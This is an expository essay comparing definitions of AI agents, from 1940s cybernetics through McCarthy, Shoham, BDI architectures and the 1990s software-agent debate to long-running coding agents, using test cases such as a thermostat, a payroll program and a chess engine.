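# Definitions of AI agents compared: perceiving, modifying, planning and acting over extended periods

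## What a definition of an agent has to decide

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts in response. People have applied the word to robots, game-playing programs, thermostats, email filters and, more recently, software built around language models (the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT). More exact definitions have roots in the 1940s. Some require only that a system sense and act. Others also require it to change its surroundings, plan ahead or keep working for a long time, so a system can be an agent under one definition but not another.

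Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, illustrates the trouble with two papers from NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Both have the word in their titles. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *MDAgents*, had language models answer medical questions while playing the parts of doctors. One model sorts each question by difficulty, another picks the specialists, and the specialists are language models too, with different instructions. An easy question goes to a single model, which returns an answer, and nothing further happens. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, trained programs to play short simulated games. In one of them the program receives an overhead image of the part of a maze it has explored, chooses where to go next, receives a new image, and continues until it reaches a treasure or 15 seconds run out.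 The treasure earns 10 points and each step costs one, and during training a human trainer adds a running score of approval by moving a mouse. (Bent calls this robotic control, but the tests involved no physical robot.)

A good result for one of these systems is very little evidence about the other. Bent worries that test suites for "agents" rest on their designers' unstated ideas of what an agent is, so scores from different suites may not measure the same thing. Bent also worries that loose definitions then pass from research into policy, where the wording determines which systems a rule covers. Bent gives examples of the confusion but does not measure how much harm it has done, though more examples are easy to find.

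### Environment, percept, action, policy and goal

A simplified robot vacuum cleaner can introduce the vocabulary. The example comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence. The robot's world has two squares, left and right. At each moment it detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing.

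The environment is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and receives its outputs, in this case the two squares and the dirt on them. A percept is what the sensors deliver at one moment, for example "left square, dirty". An action is one of the four things the robot can do. A policy is the rule that maps everything the system has perceived so far to its next action. If P is the set of possible percepts, P\* the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A the set of actions, a policy is a function π: P\* → A. It can be written as a table with a row for every possible history. With four possible percepts, the table needs about 1.4 million rows to cover histories of ten steps or fewer, but the rule "if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square" fills in every row.

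A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour serves. Russell and Norvig make this precise with a performance measure, a score for the sequence of states through which the environment passes. A poorly chosen score can reward unwanted behaviour. If the robot earns points for the dirt it collects, the best policy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment removes that incentive. The goal in this example is in the designer's scoring, since the robot's one-line rule doesn't mention clean floors. A definition that requires an agent to "have goals" has to specify whether such a goal is enough, or whether the system must itself represent what it is trying to achieve.

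### The four features

Perceiving means taking in information about the environment that can change what the system does next. This excludes sensing that cannot affect behavior. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the entrance without it. The beetle has working senses, but no information about the missing ball affects what it does. Perception also depends on the environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras perceives nothing in a dark room. Franklin and Graesser (1996) use this case in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* to argue that a system is an agent only relative to some environment.

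Modifying means changing the state of the environment, as the vacuum does when it removes dirt.

Planning means choosing an action by working out where sequences of future actions would lead. The one-line vacuum does not plan, but a more expensive model might compute several routes round the furniture and take the one that finishes before the battery dies. In the two-square world, the two robots could behave identically. Russell and Norvig distinguish the program inside the machine from the table of behaviour it produces, which an observer could in principle compile from outside. Planning is a property of the program, so anyone applying a definition that requires it must look inside the system or test it in situations where a planner and a fixed rule would behave differently. Perceiving and modifying are usually easier to check from outside.

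Acting over an extended period is the loosest of the four features, because the phrase covers three quantities that can vary separately. Persistence is continuing to run, or keeping state, from one interaction to the next. The planning horizon is how far ahead the system considers consequences when it chooses an action. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. For example, a smoke alarm persists for ten years but has no planning horizon. A navigation program can compare routes for an eight-hour drive and finish running in a second. A program that completes a day of a bookkeeper's work in four minutes has a long time horizon despite running only briefly.

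### Output, change and the closed loop

Franklin and Graesser point out that a definition of an agent can easily become empty. If the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting, then every computer program is an agent. To avoid this, a definition has to require more than output. It might require that the system change its environment, or that it change what it will later perceive.

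Producing an output, changing the environment and changing what the agent later perceives are different things, and either of the last two can happen without the other. A pocket calculator that shows "4" has produced an output but changed little beyond its own display. A garden sprinkler on a timer changes the lawn, but it has no sensor, so nothing it does can alter a later percept. A pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing changes what she perceives next but leaves the street as it was. Russell and Norvig call such actions information gathering and count them as part of rational behaviour. Franklin and Graesser write as though affecting later sensing were the same as affecting the environment.

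A system is in a closed loop when its actions change what it later perceives. The vacuum is in a closed loop because after it sucks, its next percept shows a clean square. The maze-playing program of Zhang and colleagues is in one too, since each move produces a new image. The medical system of Kim and colleagues shows that whether a loop is closed depends on where the system ends. On questions of moderate difficulty, its models exchange messages over several rounds until they agree. If the system is one of those models, the loop is closed, because the model's messages influence the replies it later receives. If the system is the whole team, the loop is not closed, because a question goes in and an answer comes out, just as with the easy questions.

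### A line or a scale

A threshold definition, such as the one Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde gave in 2009, sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) breaks their definition into four conditions: the system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms, and it steers its behaviour by them. A system that fails any of these conditions has no agency. Under a graded definition, systems are agents to a greater or lesser degree, often on several scales at once.

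A threshold gives the yes or no that a regulator or the designer of a test suite needs, but two nearly identical systems can land on opposite sides of it. Franklin and Graesser accept this. They hold that only mathematical concepts have sharp edges, but they propose a sharp definition anyway and expect it to fail for some borderline cases. A scale avoids this problem, but it doesn't settle whether a system counts as an agent until someone picks a cut-off. With several scales, some pairs of systems have no overall order. If one system plans further ahead and the other needs less supervision, the scales don't determine which is "more of an agent". A definition can also combine the approaches, as Bent's does with minimum requirements followed by five scales.

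### A fact about the system or a way of describing it

Russell and Norvig explicitly present "agent" as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could describe a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =". They don't consider that description false, but they think it doesn't help anyone understand calculators. *Agency in Physics* (2020) treats agents in physical theory similarly. A person pushing a piston or wind driving air down a mountainside can compress a gas, and the "agent" is whichever system's physical connections the account leaves out.

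Abel and colleagues argue for this attitude by taking the four conditions in turn. Someone has to choose the system's boundary, which for a program that runs on a neural network could include the whole network or only its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables appear in the causal model. Goals are a bigger problem because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having 20 degrees as its goal. Mathematically, a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with every possible behaviour, since no action scores better than any other. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if adapting only means giving different outputs for different inputs, but not if the policy itself has to change. Abel and colleagues call the full set of choices a reference frame and conclude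 that agency exists only relative to one.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, so it can't be an objective feature of anything. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, because the best poker player at the table can lose through bad cards, and two systems that behave alike can work differently inside. They propose examining how a system processes information instead. Some systems map input directly to output, some also have internal states but follow fixed rules, and some have rules that change through the system's own past activity. Kagan and colleagues treat the last property as necessary but not sufficient for agency.

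The objection seems too quick, because speed also depends on a frame of reference and it is still a fact that a car is doing 50 relative to the road. An internal measure also requires choices. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as memoryless and "bang-bang" thermostats as having internal state, but "bang-bang" is an engineer's term for on/off control, so the classification depends on how finely one describes the device. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their argument shows only that a choice is necessary. They raise the possibility, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that some frames predict a system's behaviour far better than others, and leave the selection of frames as an open problem. A frame-dependent definition can also have a sharp threshold, because whether a system is an agent may well have a yes-or-no answer once someone has fixed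 the boundary and said what counts as a goal.

### Five test systems

Comparing definitions is easier with fixed cases, each with a stated boundary.

The thermostat is a box on a wall with a temperature sensor and a switch for the boiler. A resident sets it to 20 degrees. It turns the boiler on when the room falls to 19.5 degrees and off when the room reaches 20.5. It makes no forecasts, and it runs for years. The room and the boiler are its environment.

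The payroll program example comes from Franklin and Graesser. A clerk starts the program once a month. It reads a file of hours and salaries, computes tax, writes payslips and payment instructions, and stops. Money then moves between bank accounts. The personnel department supplies the next month's file, which the program's earlier output does not normally affect.

The chess engine plays complete games on a server. After each of the opponent's moves, it receives the position and the time left on the clock. It searches possible continuations, often millions of positions a second, scores the positions where they end, and returns the move with the best outcome it can find against strong replies. Its environment is the board, the clock and the opponent, and it keeps no information from one game to the next.

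The chatbot receives one typed message and produces one reply. It cannot search the web, run programs or consult earlier conversations. A language model generates the reply piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, but this happens inside the chatbot. Outside the chatbot there is only a person, who reads the reply and may act on it.

The coding system is a language model together with a scaffold, the program that runs the model's tool calls and feeds back the results. A tool call is a structured request that makes other software do something, such as edit a file or run a test. A person asks for a sizeable piece of software, and the system works on the repository (the project's folder of code and its history) for several days, with no one approving individual steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built systems like this. According to ZenML's *Long-Running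 Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the main obstacle was that the model lost its memory between working sessions, which led to unfinished features and duplicated work. The remedy was to keep written records. AI Engineer (2026) lists a file of required features that marks whether each passes its tests, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which records every change. The scaffold also compensated for quirks of particular models. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so engineers had the scaffold clear that text and start afresh. The agent's boundary here includes the model and the scaffold, while the repository is part of the environment, as is the progress file inside it, even though that file serves as a memory.

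## Purpose, mental states and plans, 1943 to 1995

Well before anyone built a software agent, people were arguing about whether machines have purposes. A thermostat acts to reduce the gap between a room's temperature and the one a resident has chosen. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", an influential 1943 paper, treated purpose in both machines and animals as control of roughly this kind. Later writers asked when it helps to describe a machine as believing or wanting something, and how a system with limited time to think should hold on to a plan. Most later definitions of an agent draw on at least one of these ideas.

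### Purpose as feedback

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's war work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on an anti-aircraft predictor, which had to forecast from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. They went on to classify behaviour in general with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The three define behaviour as any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside, and they deliberately ignore how the object works inside. Each row of the table subdivides the class named first in the row above.

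| Division | What decides it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | A thrown object and a soaring bird are passive |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one can interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful; a roulette wheel and a clock are not |
| With or without feedback | Whether signals from the goal alter the behaviour while it is under way | A machine that steers by the light of its target has feedback; a snake striking at a frog moves too fast for it |
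| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object extrapolates | A cat runs to where the mouse will be; an amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to |

A goal in this scheme is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The feedback is negative: the remaining error controls the behaviour and holds back output that would overshoot. A machine chasing a moving light can still miss if it turns too far, because it then receives a stronger signal to turn back and overshoots further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

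The cat makes a first-order prediction because it forecasts only one path. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target makes a second-order prediction, which requires foreseeing the paths of both the target and the stone. The cat's prediction falls short of planning, because the cat need not compare several sequences of its own actions, but something other than the present error still guides its behavior.

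The paper classifies behaviour and does not define an agent, but later definitions that require goals involve the same choices. The thermostat is hard to classify. The boiler supplies the energy that warms the room, and if the boiler belongs to the thermostat's environment, the box on the wall only controls energy that stays outside it. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such behaviour as passive, like the soaring bird's, so on a strict reading the question of purpose does not arise for the box. The box and the boiler together are active, purposeful, guided by feedback and non-predictive. The payroll program receives no signal from any goal while it runs, so at best it resembles the snake. The chess engine has both feedback and prediction, because it receives the opponent's reply to each move and searches ahead.

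The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that feedback alone does not give purpose. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor had rejected nearly everything in the 1943 paper, including its use of "correlation" and the claim that a system may reach a final condition. Those two criteria are too weak to establish purpose. A wind-up clock whose spring gives out at noon has reached a final condition and has a definite correlation in time with noon, yet the 1943 paper denies that clocks have purposes. Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock but still admits a star like the sun. When the star's core burns faster, it expands and cools, which slows the burning. The star supplies its own energy and corrects its own deviations, but hardly anyone would say it is trying to stay at a certain temperature.

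Signals from the goal don't seem necessary either. Someone can search a drawer for matches that aren't there, and so receive no signals from them. Rosenblueth and colleagues partly answer this in their closing pages, where they treat the error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. A system can be compared with a standard even if its goal does not exist. A thermostat's standard is the setting on its dial, but a star has nothing comparable. Identifying the standard requires either looking inside the object, which their method rules out, or relying on the observer's interpretation, which they admit is vague. Taylor also remarked that people can know what they are trying to do without observing their own behaviour.

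Taylor's objection shows that feedback is not a complete account of purpose, but feedback still makes an observable difference to behavior. A homing torpedo and a gun shell may both hit a ship. An observer can tell them apart by moving the ship after launch, because only the torpedo will change course to follow it.

### Mental states as descriptions

Even without agreement on what gives a machine a purpose, one can ask when it is worth describing the machine as having one. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", does this in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considers it legitimate to say that a machine believes or wants something when this conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it.

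McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off at one degree above the setting and on at one degree below. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it: the room is too cold, the room is too hot, or the room is OK. He also ascribes one goal to it, that the room should be OK. It has no beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. McCarthy calls this description legitimate, partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy, but concedes that it helps only modestly because anyone can understand a thermostat without it. The description is slightly more useful for thermostats as a class, since devices that measure temperature in different ways can share the same three beliefs.

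McCarthy sets fairly strict rules for ascribing beliefs to machines. Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. McCarthy doubts that a single general formula for B could cover every machine, and proposes a test β(W, M, B) of whether a particular B is a good account of machine M in world W. Under a good B, the machine's beliefs are reasonably consistent and change through observation or inference, and its behaviour can be explained, as far as possible, as doing what it believes will achieve its goals. Among accounts that explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so stones are ascribed none. A machine's complexity has little to do with whether it can be ascribed beliefs. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe them to cars, although cars are more complex than thermostats.

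A fault in McCarthy's own heating shows why describing thermostats as having beliefs can be useful. The upstairs was too hot, so the upstairs thermostat might have mistakenly believed that it was cold, or the furnace thermostat might have been mistaken about the water. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. The family had no reason to say that the system knew it had failed, since nothing in it registered the failure.

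The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of treating a system the intentional stance. One could predict a chess engine's moves from the physics of its chips or from its design, but an opponent does better to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) presents Dennett's question as whether one can coherently view a system as having intentions, not whether it really has them.

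Even a light switch can be coherently described as an agent. In Shoham's example, it is a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that someone wants current, and people tell it what they want by flicking it. As with Russell and Norvig's calculator, the description isn't wrong but adds nothing, because anyone who uses it already has a simpler mechanical explanation. Shoham nevertheless calls a system an agent if someone chooses to describe its state in mental terms, such as what it believes, has decided or has promised to do. He accepts that anything can therefore be an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings later called a mentalistic notion of this sort a strong notion of agency. Shoham does, however, set three conditions for using a mental term responsibly. There must be a precise theory of the term, a demonstration that the component of the machine obeys the theory, and some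 real use for the theory in analysing or designing the machine.

Shoham's example of a use that meets these conditions is the analysis of computer networks. Researchers defined a processor as knowing a fact in a given state of the network if the fact is true in every possible state of the network in which that processor's local state is the same. This let them prove things about networks that would have been very cumbersome to state in terms of the processors' internal states. By the same definition, a thermostat with a cold reading knows that the room is cold only if the room is cold in every possible state of the system that gives that reading. If a draught on the sensor could produce the same reading in a warm room, the thermostat doesn't know that the room is cold, even when it is.

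On this approach, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what the description is for. Someone studying a single thermostat can do without beliefs and goals, but someone looking for a fault in a house with several controllers may save time by asking which of them has a false belief. Both can be right about the same thermostat, and examining its wiring would not settle whether it is an agent. This makes it hard to set a threshold for agency, because a light switch qualifies if the description only has to be coherent, and the result varies with the user if it has to be useful. Much later, researchers built formal tests on Dennett's idea so that comparing descriptions would depend less on taste.

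On this view, agency may be just a measure of ignorance. Shoham notes that young children say clouds move because they follow people around, and that they give up such explanations as they learn more. Perhaps a sufficiently good neuroscience would likewise lead us to stop explaining people's behavior by their beliefs. McCarthy, however, argues that mental descriptions remain useful even to someone with complete information. He imagines robots in Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some configurations of cells can work as computers, so the robots could be built from cells and know every rule and the grid's exact starting state. A robot's simulation of its whole world would always run slower than the world itself. No shortcut could work for every configuration either, because a robot could use it to predict its own future and then do something else. McCarthy claims,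 while admitting he has no proof, that a successful robot would have to predict its rivals by ascribing beliefs and purposes to them. That seems plausible, and it makes the usefulness of mental descriptions depend on limited time as well as limited knowledge.

### Plans as commitments

Shoham's list of mental components includes commitments, which behave differently from beliefs. In one scenario, a welding robot called Calvin promises at eight in the morning to weld ten car bodies for Alfred. When Brenda asks it at 12:15 to commit to four more special orders that day, it declines because six of Alfred's cars are still waiting. Calvin's reason for declining comes from its earlier promise and could not have come from its sensors.

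The philosopher Michael Bratman had given an account of such decisions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), arguing that intentions play a part in reasoning that beliefs and desires together cannot. People have too little time to weigh every option at every moment, so they settle some matters in advance. The resulting plans are partial. Someone who decides on Monday to visit a sister on Saturday has settled where to be, but can choose the train later. Because of this intention, the person has to work out how to get there, rules out conflicting options, such as a dinner at home that evening, without comparing their merits, and keeps track of whether the attempt is succeeding. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) turned these roles into formal logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

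Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, apply Bratman's idea to software that must act in a changing world. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Their main example is air traffic control at an airport. The system needs beliefs, meaning stored information about the environment, because a single reading never covers all of it. Wind data, for instance, come only from some aircraft at some places. It needs desires, meaning information about its objectives and priorities, because it may not be able to meet all its objectives together. Decision theory would have the system choose afresh whenever the world changes, but the calculation takes time, and the world may change again before it finishes. An ordinary computer program runs to the end even if its task no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff instead have the system store its chosen course of action, which is its intention, and reconsider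 it only sometimes.

McCarthy's stuck valve makes a suitable errand for their control loop. Suppose that a BDI program runs the heating, the valve sticks on a Monday, and the program can send messages and place orders. It has a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and subgoals. On Monday a flow sensor reports that the valve did not close, and the report joins a queue of events. One pass through the loop then goes like this:

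1. The option generator reads the queue and finds two plans that a stuck valve triggers: replace the valve, or shut down the whole system whenever the upstairs gets too hot.
2. The deliberator chooses replacement.
3. The program adds this plan to its intentions. The plan has three subgoals, which are to obtain a valve, have a plumber fit it and check that the flow stops. It contains no plumber's name and no date.
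4. The program carries out an action that is due now, and orders a valve.
5. It collects new events, in this case a message from the supplier that promises delivery on Wednesday.
6. It drops desires and intentions that have succeeded, so the intention to place an order goes.
7. It drops any that have become impossible, finds none, and returns to the first step.

On Tuesday the loop runs thousands of times, but almost nothing happens because no action is due. An advertisement for a new heating system arrives. Installing one would conflict with the existing intention, so the program can reject the option without calculating the savings. On Wednesday the supplier writes that the valve is out of production. The program drops the order as impossible but keeps the subgoal of obtaining a valve, which returns to the queue and triggers a plan to try another supplier. That supplier can deliver on Thursday,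 so the program books a plumber for Friday. When the plumber has finished and the sensor shows that the flow stops, the program drops the remaining intention as achieved.

The designer chooses how firmly the program keeps its commitments. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which rejects any change in its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments, so it would keep waiting for the discontinued valve. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs end a commitment. An open-minded agent also lets a change in its desires end one, for example if the owner decides to demolish the house.

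The errand lasts five days because the intentions persist, but it involves very little planning, since someone wrote the plans beforehand and the program only selects them by trigger and precondition. Rao and Georgeff chose this arrangement because their ideal version of the loop would have to prove theorems about everything that follows from its beliefs. No program can guarantee to do that, let alone in the time available when aircraft are landing. The chess engine does nearly the reverse, looking many moves ahead but choosing afresh after each reply. Looking ahead and staying committed are separate abilities, so a definition that includes planning should specify which is required. The thermostat has neither ability. McCarthy can ascribe beliefs and a goal to it, but it never chooses a course of action that it would have to remember.

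Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, OASIS, was in trials at Sydney airport on live radar data, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. Each arriving aircraft had its own agent, and other agents modelled the wind or worked out the landing order. The sequencing agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its chosen order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind changed but every arrival time was still achievable, it did not recalculate the order, although strict decision theory would have required it to.

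### When to think again

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used simulation to test how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, had built to compare ways of reasoning in a world that changes unpredictably. Holes appear on a grid with obstacles, and the agent scores points by reaching them before they vanish. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world's clock ran relative to the agent's, which changed how much could happen during each of the agent's steps, and measured the share of available points that each agent collected.

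Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast. Suppose a hole is ten steps away and making a plan takes a quarter as long as a step. The bold agent plans once and arrives in the time of 10.25 steps. The cautious agent plans before each step and takes 12.5, and the extra time is wasted if nothing has moved. But if the hole vanishes after the third step, the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square, while the cautious one turns towards another hole. If planning took no time, the cautious agent would lose no time by replanning, so the result depends on how long planning takes as well as on how fast the world changes.

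The experiment used a small artificial grid, so the speed at which caution becomes the better strategy there can't be applied to an airport or a household. It does show that reconsidering more often is not always better, even for an agent in a closed loop. Sensing again and deliberating again are also separate steps, and each takes time. Rao and Georgeff's compromise assumes that the system can recognise significant changes instantly, so it can keep watching the world and reopen the plan only when something relevant has happened. If checking whether a change matters takes as long as making a new plan, the compromise saves no time.

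Among the test systems, the payroll program is bold because once the clerk starts it, it runs to the end even if someone corrects the salaries in the meantime. The chess engine is cautious, but it loses only time on the clock because the pieces don't move while it calculates.

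## The software agent debate of the 1990s

By the mid-1990s researchers were building agents that had no body and controlled no machinery. Sumpy moved around the directories of a Unix file system, compressed some files, backed up others, and put itself to sleep when the computer was busy. Julia moved through a MUD, a text-based world that many people could enter over the internet, and talked to the people there. Virtual Mattie exchanged emails with seminar organisers and sent out announcements. Because these agents were themselves programs, people needed a definition to distinguish them from ordinary software, which they didn't need for robots. Franklin and Graesser begin their paper with a typical conversation in which someone mentions working on autonomous agents and a colleague answers that agents sound just like computer programs.

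One way to narrow the definition of an agent was to exclude software. Jose Brustoloni's 1991 definition required "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", which Franklin and Graesser take to rule out programs altogether. Russell and Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, consider the difference between real and artificial environments unimportant. They care about how complex the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, its percepts and its goals. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt works in a real environment, but the lighting never changes, only parts come past, and the robot can only accept or reject each one. A program that flies a detailed simulator of a Boeing 747 has to choose among a wide variety of actions in real time. Their view seems right, and the case for including Sumpy, which compresses files, is even easier to make, since a file's owner will notice that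 it has changed. But anyone who counts Sumpy as an agent needs some other way to exclude ordinary software.

### The competing definitions

Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions, along with the FAQ from a software agents mailing list, which did not offer an authoritative one. They suspected that each definition grew out of the examples its author had in mind, and the differences seem to fit this. David Smith, Allen Cypher and James Spohrer at Apple had built KidSim, a tool for programming simulated characters without a programming language, and defined an agent as a persistent piece of software dedicated to a specific purpose. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, writing about artificial life and entertainment, defined agents as systems in a "complex dynamic environment" that sense and act autonomously to achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford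 required continuous perception, action and reasoning. An IBM white paper described software that carries out operations for a user or another program, with some independence and some knowledge of the user's goals. Michael Coen, who was developing a system for building software agents at MIT, defined them as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information.

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave two definitions of an agent. Their weak notion has four properties: autonomy (operating without direct human intervention and having some control over its actions and internal state), social ability (communicating with other agents and possibly people), reactivity (responding in good time to changes it perceives), and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuing goals). Their strong notion adds that people design or describe the system in mental terms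 such as belief and intention, as Shoham did. Franklin and Graesser quote only the weak notion. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) attributes a different sentence to Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 work, about a computing system capable of "flexible and autonomous action to meet its design objectives". Botti goes on to explain "flexible" as including social ability, which the sentence does not otherwise mention.

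| Definition | Perceiving | Modifying | Planning | Duration | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brustoloni (1991) | Timely response to outside events | Action in the real world | Not required | Not mentioned | Purpose; a physical setting |
| Smith, Cypher and Spohrer (1994) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not required | Persistence | One special purpose; an agenda of its own |
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | Required | Acts upon the environment, but a display is enough | Not required | Not mentioned | It is enough that someone can view the system this way |
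| Maes (1995) | Required | Acts in the environment | Not required | Not mentioned | Autonomy; goals; a complex, changing environment |
| Hayes-Roth (1995) | Required | Must affect conditions in the environment | Reasoning, which may include planning | Continuous operation | Reasoning |
| Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), weak | Required | Responds to changes | Not required | Not mentioned | Communication; autonomy; initiative |
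| Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), strong | As in the weak notion | As in the weak notion | Not required, though the system may have intentions | Not mentioned | Mental concepts |
| IBM | Not mentioned | Carries out operations | Not required | Not mentioned | Acting for a user or another program |
| Coen | Implied by dialogue | Transfers information | Not required | Not mentioned | Dialogue and negotiation |
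| Franklin and Graesser (1996) | Required | Must affect what the system later senses | Not required | Acts over time | An agenda of its own |

None of these definitions explicitly requires planning. Hayes-Roth's comes closest, but Franklin and Graesser point out that if "reasoning" is interpreted broadly, her agents can also act by reflex. Duration appears in only three rows. Coen's definition appears to have almost nothing in common with most of the others, though a program can hardly negotiate without receiving and sending messages.

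Two more definitions in the survey made very different demands. In a white paper on mobile agents, the word covers two separate concepts, autonomous execution and reasoning about a particular domain. Lenny Foner wanted an agent to collaborate with its user, hold a dialogue, be trustworthy, and cope gracefully with misunderstandings on either side. These conditions would suit someone choosing an assistant, but trustworthiness depends partly on the user, so the same program could be an agent for one person and not for another.

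Franklin and Graesser trace much of the disagreement to two ordinary meanings of "agent": someone who acts, and someone who acts in place of another with permission. Someone who acts for another, such as an estate agent, is still acting, so they define the broader meaning and treat service to a user as optional. This lets them count computer viruses as software agents, alongside task-specific programs like Sumpy and entertainment programs like Julia. IBM's definition fits a virus poorly because a virus doesn't serve the infected machine's owner, though one might say that it works for its author.

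### Franklin and Graesser's definition, clause by clause

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is "situated within and a part of" some environment, senses it, and acts on it over time. The system must do this "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions must affect what it will sense later. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) explains each clause with examples.

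An agent's environment can be simple. A thermostat's consists of a single variable, the temperature, while Sumpy's is a file system and Julia's is a MUD. A person's environment excludes most of the universe, including subatomic particles and the stars of distant galaxies, because people don't ordinarily sense or affect them. Calling the agent "a part of" its environment accounts for the fact that a robot can get in its own way and a program takes up space on the disk it is tidying, though it blurs the usual division between a system and what lies outside it.

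Sensing means receiving part of the environment's state. Sumpy does this by issuing Unix commands, such as the one that lists the files in a directory. Virtual Mattie senses only incoming e-mail.

The requirement that an agent act is harder to apply. Franklin defines an action as something that changes the state of an environment, but not every change is an action, since planets move without acting. When a carpenter drives a nail with a hammer, the carpenter acts and the hammer is an instrument. By the same reasoning, a clerk acts when a payroll program produces cheques. Yet Franklin says that a thermostat does act. The two cases do differ, because a resident sets the thermostat's temperature and leaves, while the clerk has to start the payroll program each month. But Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions in this sense. If so, one has to know whether a system is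 an agent before one can say whether it acts, so only the other clauses of the definition can help decide whether it is an agent.

"Over time" means that the system keeps going. Franklin and Graesser write that a software agent typically runs until its own program stops it, and a simulated creature runs until another one eats it. Several scheduling programs may come together to arrange a meeting for their users and then disperse, perhaps never to form the same group again. Franklin and Graesser apply the requirement to such groups too, and call this one a society of agents but not itself an agent, because it doesn't persist.

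An agenda comes from what Franklin calls drives. Animals get their drives from evolution and machines get theirs from designers, so an agenda can be a system's "own" even though someone else chose it. A thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range. Sumpy has four, which its programmers wrote into the code without representing them as drives. Virtual Mattie has about six, each explicitly represented. Franklin concedes that describing a drive like Sumpy's amounts to describing a straightforward causal mechanism. By that standard, the payroll program also has an agenda, to pay people the right amount, so the agenda clause excludes very little.

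The last clause requires a closed loop. Franklin adds that the agent's sensors and actions have to fit its environment, so that it can sense what matters for its needs and act on it.

Franklin and Graesser mention a further condition that they leave out of their definition, which is that no one else has to supply the system's input or interpret and use its output. This would exclude many programs that depend on a person for both. It is stricter than their definition, under which that person could count as part of the environment.

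Under the definition, an agent can contain other agents. Sumpy has four parts, called Wanderer, Compressor, Back-Up and Sleepy. Each has its own access to the file system, its own small agenda and its own effect on what it senses next, so each is itself an agent. Some parts can suppress the actions of others, but Franklin and Graesser argue that a suppressed part is still autonomous, as is a person in a lift or in jail who has lost freedom of movement. In other layered programs, the lowest layer does all the sensing and the highest does all the acting. Their layers are unlikely to be agents, because no single layer both senses and acts.

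### The payroll program and the thermostat

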